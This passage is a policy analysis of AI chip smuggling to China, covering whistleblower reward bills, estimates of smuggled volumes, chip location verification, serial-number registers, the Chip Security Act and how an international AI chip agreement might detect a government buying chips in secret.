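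A careful lawyer would want a promise from the Justice Department before filing for a reward, but under the Senate text that could endanger the award. The information must not be known to the Commerce Department "from any other source", so prosecutors could disqualify the informant by telling Commerce what he had told them. The House version fixes this with an exception for an informant who was the original source.

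To qualify, a participant must also provide the information without being asked by an official. CW-1, who revealed the GPUs in Virginia after law enforcement approached him, would probably not have qualified. The representative who described the New Jersey pallets might have qualified, depending on who made contact first. The researcher Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that BIS should be able to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

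### Informants abroad

An employee in Singapore or Malaysia could collect a reward under the bill but might have little protection if his employer retaliated. Both versions let a dismissed informant sue in a US court for his job, double back pay and legal costs. The worker who earned $40,000 could recover $80,000 for a year out of work, if his employer had the money. But neither text clearly extends this right to people who work abroad. In 2014 a US appeals court rejected a similar claim by Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens in China, because the financial whistleblower law's protections did not apply outside the United States.

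The Commerce Department must generally keep an informant's identity secret, but it could share it with a foreign law enforcement authority on whatever terms it considered appropriate. The Singapore police, for example, might learn the name of an informant who had lied to a server maker in Singapore. An informant in China would have to consider the country's broad counter-espionage law before sending business records to the US government, because reporting could lead to a long prison sentence there.

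The table summarises who can use each programme. "No public case" leaves open the possibility of confidential reports.

| Programme | Can a guilty participant use it? | Can a foreigner or an employee abroad? | Used in an AI chip case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department corporate policy | Companies only | Foreign companies, yes; employees, no | No public case |
| BIS voluntary disclosure | Yes, but only for lower civil penalties | Yes | TSMC reported a violation to US authorities |
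| SDNY's February 2026 programme | Companies only; replaced in March 2026 | Foreign companies, in principle; employees, no | No public case |
| SDNY's 2024 programme for individuals | Yes, with exclusions that probably cover most chip cases | In principle | No public case |
| Treasury rewards | Yes, unless convicted of a related crime | Yes | No public case |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Not expressly excluded, but no immunity | Yes; protection from dismissal abroad is doubtful | Not in force when last reported |

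The bill would probably attract more honest outsiders than guilty participants. An honest employee of a large company has no penalty to fear, and his employer can pay a fine large enough to make the reward worthwhile. The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, on which the bill is modelled, has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. But the SEC regulates companies and financial firms with the money to pay large fines. A chip smuggling scheme may include only one such company, the seller, which the smugglers may have deceived.

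Compliance staff would face extra restrictions, even though they are often the first to suspect a buyer. Under both versions, they generally could not collect a reward for what they learned through that work unless they had reported it internally at least 120 days earlier. The wait gives the company a chance to act on the warning, which is reasonable if the goods are still in its warehouse, but it may be too long if they are already shipping. Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks.

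## Whether one report stops the trade

The fifth premise is that a report stops a scheme and that other schemes do not make up for the lost shipments. Even a reward large enough to bring a smuggler forward would achieve little if the customer in China could place the same order through another company a month later. Court papers show what happened to particular schemes, but testing the premise also requires knowing roughly how many chips reach China in total and whether that number changes after an arrest.

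### What a report costs the smugglers

The most direct cost of a report to smugglers is the seized goods. Suppose they buy servers at the maker's price, resell them in China at *m* times that price, and lose a fraction *f* of them to seizures. If they have paid for every server, they break even when (1 − *f*)*m* = 1, so *f* = 1 − 1/*m*. Resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Smugglers could therefore lose a third to a half of their goods before they started losing money, ignoring shipping and other costs.

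Investigators estimate that Alan Hsu's network in Houston lost two thirds of its goods by value. That should be enough to ruin a smuggling business, although customers who had paid in advance may have borne much of the loss. But much of the trade may be run by smugglers who haven't been caught and so have lost nothing.

A report can also close a front company and frighten its partners. Aperia International's alleged sales to Shi Bingzhe's companies ended in the same month as the Singapore police raids. But other smugglers quickly replaced what they had lost. Goods that Hsu's company had bought were in a New York warehouse within weeks of the Atlanta detention. Tommy Shad English allegedly went back to the same server maker with a second Thai company within about three months.

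Suppose a scheme runs for an average of *L* months before somebody exposes it, and the buyer then needs *r* months to set up another. Chips then flow for *L*/(*L* + *r*) of the time. The table starts with *L* = 15 months, about as long as the alleged lies in the Aperia case lasted, and then halves *L* to show what would happen if informants became twice as effective.

| Time needed to replace the scheme | Share of time chips flow if schemes last 15 months | If schemes last 7.5 months |
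|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% |
| 12 months | 56% | 38% |

If replacing an exposed scheme takes a month, exposing schemes twice as fast hardly reduces the flow of chips. Raising the replacement time from one month to twelve reduces it far more, even if nobody reports anything sooner.

### How many chips reach China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS extrapolated from known cases along two routes. In one, small front companies buy chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies buy large quantities directly and send some on to China.

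Epoch AI built on this work to estimate in two ways how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first method adds up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each is likely to sell. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100), with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

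| Year | Chips smuggled, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The number of chips rose by about two thirds, and the computing power tripled because smugglers moved on to Blackwell chips. The increase came in the year of the Singapore raids, the Atlanta detention and the New Jersey seizure, which seems to count against the fifth premise. But the ranges for the two years overlap so much that the increase is uncertain. The figures also stop in December 2025, just after agents made the Houston and Janford arrests and before they made any in the Super Micro case. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption may have reduced the flow since then.

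The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged trade in Epoch AI's list, which totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro scheme makes up about 141,000 and Megaspeed about 111,000. Both figures are doubtful. The Super Micro figure counts all $2.5 billion of Company-1's servers as having gone to China, although Epoch AI's model allows for as little as half. The Megaspeed figure is derived from press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs and that Nvidia found equipment equal to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage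 or in transit.

Even so, if Epoch AI's median estimate is taken as the total, Company-1 alone would have supplied between a tenth and a fifth of everything smuggled in those two years. Exposing it in early 2024 could have noticeably reduced the whole trade, because few front companies could have replaced purchases of that size.

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no informant comes forward. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, since an importer in China has little reason to hide goods that are legal to sell there. It could also have other causes, because customs services classify the same goods differently or leave out goods in transit. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates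 illicit networks, also used trade data to identify diverted chips. It covered only six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

Black-market prices could show whether arrests reduce the supply, because scarcer chips should cost more. Nobody appears to have published prices from before and after a major arrest. In the deals that Epoch AI lists, one trader sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million, a mark-up of 106 per cent, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent. These mark-ups are too far apart to show a trend.

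Changes in the rules have had a more visible effect. The Financial Times's estimate of at least $1 billion in smuggled chips covers the three months after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the government lifted the restriction in July.

### Whether smuggled chips can run a data centre

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". If so, exposing a few large schemes might be enough to stop the trade, because buyers could not make good use of the chips that small smugglers still brought in.

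The policy analyst Lennart Heim partly agrees. He told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the 100,000 or more GPUs that the most advanced AI models need. But smaller quantities could be useful to research institutions or to military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia responded that China's own chips were more than enough for its military.

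Domestic chips do not seem to have been enough for China's AI companies. By 2025, only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS. Many of the others could have used Nvidia chips that were legal to buy at the time. According to an anonymous US official cited by The Wire China, the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were not legal to buy.

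Nvidia has changed its position on whether smuggling happens. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He first acknowledged it in his Senate testimony of December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Given Heim's distinction, reports are more likely to stop the largest projects than the trade as a whole. A company assembling a cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs matching machines at about the same time, so losing half of them could delay the whole project. A university that wants sixteen GPUs can wait or try another seller.

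### Which link is hardest to replace

The front company is the easiest party to replace. Hsu already had a dormant one, and English allegedly simply named a second Thai company. Small traders are plentiful. Researcher Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that "quite a lot of people" smuggle opportunistically, often from an ordinary trading company that has noticed how profitable GPUs are.

Sellers can make front companies harder to replace by asking buyers for things that take time to build. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that rent out GPUs, to provide lists of their customers before it allocates any chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre is late. A smuggler can invent a customer list, but Nvidia can check it by phoning the customers.

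A well-placed insider is much harder to find than a front company. Few people have the authority that Wally Liaw had at Super Micro, and a broker who approaches the wrong manager creates a witness. But smugglers may not have to rely on one person. Of the nine people charged in Taiwan, one worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro. The indictment in that case alleges that 74 of the 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. Hsu apparently managed without an insider, so losing one may make the orders smaller without ending them.

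The sellers are the hardest to replace. A handful of companies make most of the servers in these cases, and almost all the servers contain Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). A smuggler can't get around such a decision by registering another company in Singapore, and has to buy in a different country, perhaps the United States, or find someone who already owns the servers.

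Measures against whole countries also hurt honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a Malaysian office, feared that the new licence requirement could end up "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Smugglers therefore usually deceive the link they most need. A deceived seller cannot defect, but it can act on a defector's information. If a broker tells BIS about one shipment, the buyer may lose that shipment. If BIS then passes the real customer's name to Nvidia and every server maker, they can check other orders for the same phone numbers, addresses and bank accounts, and the buyer may need much longer to start again.

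### Customers in China and lawful substitutes

A report is unlikely to remove the customer. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, and reporters found roughly 70 to 100 distributors or shops offering them there in 2024, according to Epoch AI. These businesses keep their money and contacts after an arrest in New York. Two of the four defendants in the Super Micro case are still fugitives, and one of them, Shuwei Shao, could presumably pay for another order if he found someone to place it.

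Lawful substitutes reduce the demand for smuggled chips more reliably, but their availability changes. The Wire China expected licensed H200 sales to dampen smuggling, but Nvidia then stopped those sales. Chinese companies can still rent computing power from foreign data centres that stay below the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

A Chinese company that loses its smuggler can therefore rent chips, wait for an H200 licence, buy Huawei chips or find another smuggler. If the first three options become harder, it will pay more for smuggling, and higher prices should attract replacements sooner. Congress may restrict some of these options. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills that legislators want to add to the annual defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and target remote access, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip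 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### How a chip can prove where it is

Some tools could find diverted chips without anyone reporting them. The best known is location verification, in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres to the north-east. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip also signs its reply with a secret key, so another machine cannot answer for it.

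This would have been a serious problem for Company-1, because the dummy servers that Super Micro's auditors allegedly counted did not work and could not have responded.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes the method's limits. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it does not show who is using a chip. Well-resourced adversaries might make a chip appear somewhere else, for example by extracting its key and using it in a machine in Malaysia. Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support signed replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, counters that working prototypes of location verification already exist on H100s.

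Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. The requirement would not have applied to Hsu, who told Lenovo that his first customer was in the United States.

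A chip that never connects to the internet can't report anything. Chipmakers could make chips stop working unless they check in, but Nvidia strongly opposes such "kill switches" on the grounds that hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The other option is to ask the registered owner where the chip has gone. The owner may be a front company that has already disappeared, but the sellers would then know not to supply the same people again.

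If chips had to check in every month, a scheme might be exposed after about one month instead of fifteen. In the earlier model, chips would then flow 50 per cent of the time instead of 94, even if replacements still took only a month. This estimate may be too optimistic, because smugglers would try to ship as much as possible before the first check, and Company-1 allegedly moved very large quantities within weeks.

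### Serial-number registers

To ask an owner about a missing chip, BIS needs a list of who owns which chip. CNAS recommends that BIS require companies to notify it of exports, reexports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. Under that rule, each of the 41 transactions between Aperia International and Shi's companies in the Singapore case could have required a notice. Failing to notify BIS would itself be a violation, whatever the buyer suspected about where the servers were going.

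Inspectors with a list of serial numbers could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every machine. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *s* of them, the chance that all of them turn up is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*s*</sup>. Megaspeed's reported gap of 50,000 out of 136,000 GPUs is 37 per cent, so a sample of ten would have had a 1 per cent chance of missing it. If 5 per cent were missing, inspectors would need to check 59 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

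The list has to come from the seller, because a smuggler would leave the missing chips off his own list. Inspectors would also need to read serial numbers electronically from working chips, since Willy Sun allegedly changed the serial-number stickers before the Commerce Department's visit. A register would add paperwork for honest resellers and would do little good if nobody at BIS had time to follow up on discrepancies. It would also miss sales within the United States unless the rule covered them.

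### The Chip Security Act

Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some of these checks compulsory. It would oblige the Commerce Department to make companies track where their advanced chips are after shipping them abroad, or keep checking their stock. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Scott as the last legislator whose approval was needed. The Act was not yet law on 4 December.

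The bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These are very different safeguards. Company-1's executives allegedly signed false statements for years, so a rule that accepted a buyer's word would not have caught them.

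The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sees a catch-22 in the industry's demand that the technology work globally before the law requires it. The industry's objection is stronger against location signals than against inspections, which companies already carry out.

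Beijing objects for other reasons, and denounced the restrictions as a threat to global supply chains when legislators moved to put the three measures in the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese customers might also avoid lawful American chips that can report their location. To reduce such fears, the draft leaves out consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

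### A government that buys chips in secret

If several governments agree to limit how many advanced AI chips each has, one of them might cheat by secretly buying more. That government would face the same practical problems as a commercial smuggler but would have much more power over the people involved.

A smuggling network run by a government would still need many parties. The government can provide its own front companies, carriers and customs officers, but unless it can make the chips itself, it also needs foreign sellers and probably foreign brokers. It must then run the chips somewhere, and at about ten kilowatts for each eight-GPU server, 100,000 GPUs would draw 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among the ways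 to find a secret data centre without the suspected country's cooperation.

Many people would have to know about the project, but official secrecy gives them a reason to keep quiet that smugglers lack. The leak rates that David Grimes estimated in 2016 fit this case better than smuggling, because all three of his examples were secrets inside government agencies. If 2,000 people knew about the project for two years, it would have a 38 per cent chance of staying secret at his highest leak rate and a 98 per cent chance at his lowest. All three secrets came out in the United States, where newspapers could publish them, so the rates could be lower in a country without a free press.

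The third premise, that some participants gain more by reporting than by staying silent, is much weaker for the government's own staff. An engineer whose government approves of the work doesn't need leniency. Reporting it could lead to a long prison sentence for espionage, and the engineer may believe in the project. A foreign government could offer money and asylum, but relatives left behind would still be at risk.

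Staff would also need somewhere safe to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that can intimidate its own staff might weaken all three human layers at once. It would need other ways to defeat the hardware layers, but a state might have the resources to fake a chip's location.

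Foreign suppliers remain exposed because they live under the laws of another government, which can arrest them, offer them leniency or pay them a reward. A broker in Singapore or a manager at a server maker in Taiwan may not know that his customer is a state, but he may well know that the declared end user is false. If the agreement's members wanted to encourage informants, protecting employees in the countries that supply chips would probably achieve more than appealing to officials in the country they suspect.

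A report would also have a different purpose. Nobody can arrest a government, and a government can set up new front companies almost without limit. But the other members may not need the report to stop the purchases directly. If the report gives an address, they can demand an inspection, and they would learn something even from a refusal. They could then cut off supplies, suspend their own commitments or leave the agreement. The government could much more easily deny an anonymous claim without an address or serial numbers.

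Chip accounting could provide evidence without any informant. Members would compare what designers and factories say they have produced with what each country declares, and investigate any difference. The comparison would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. An error of 1 per cent in that total would be 220,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for everything smuggled into China in 2024.

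The agreement would also need to deal with chips smuggled before it began. A register of new sales would not include them, so a government could comply fully from the first day and still have a hidden stock of several hundred thousand. Members could try to trace old sales from the designers' records, but many of the front companies that bought the chips no longer exist, and their owners would have to confess to a crime to help. A country that makes its own advanced chips would be even harder to check, because it would have no foreign suppliers to expose it. Other members would have to inspect its factories or rely on its own citizens to come forward.
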